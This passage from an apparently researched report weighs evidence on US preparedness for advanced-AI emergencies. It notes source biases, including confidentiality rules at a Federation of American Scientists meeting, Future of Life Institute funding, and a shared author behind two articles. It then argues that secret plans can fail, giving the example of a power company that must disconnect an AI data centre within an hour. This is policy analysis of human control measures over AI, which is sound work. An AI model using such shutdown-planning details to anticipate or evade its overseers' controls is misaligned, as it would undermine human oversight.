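The American assessments therefore give much stronger evidence of missing laws and weak civilian agencies than of missing military or intelligence plans. Officials attended the Federation of American Scientists meeting, but its confidentiality rules prevent readers from knowing whether anyone with access to secret plans said they were inadequate. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded and co-hosted the meeting, so the participants may have been more worried than most officials. Both assessments predate the June order. The Center for American Progress article and the later Lawfare article on the unpublished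 framework have the same author, so they are not independent opinions.

Keeping a plan secret can also make it fail. If the plan requires a power company to disconnect a data centre within an hour, someone there has to know in advance that the order might come, whose order to trust, and which switch to use.
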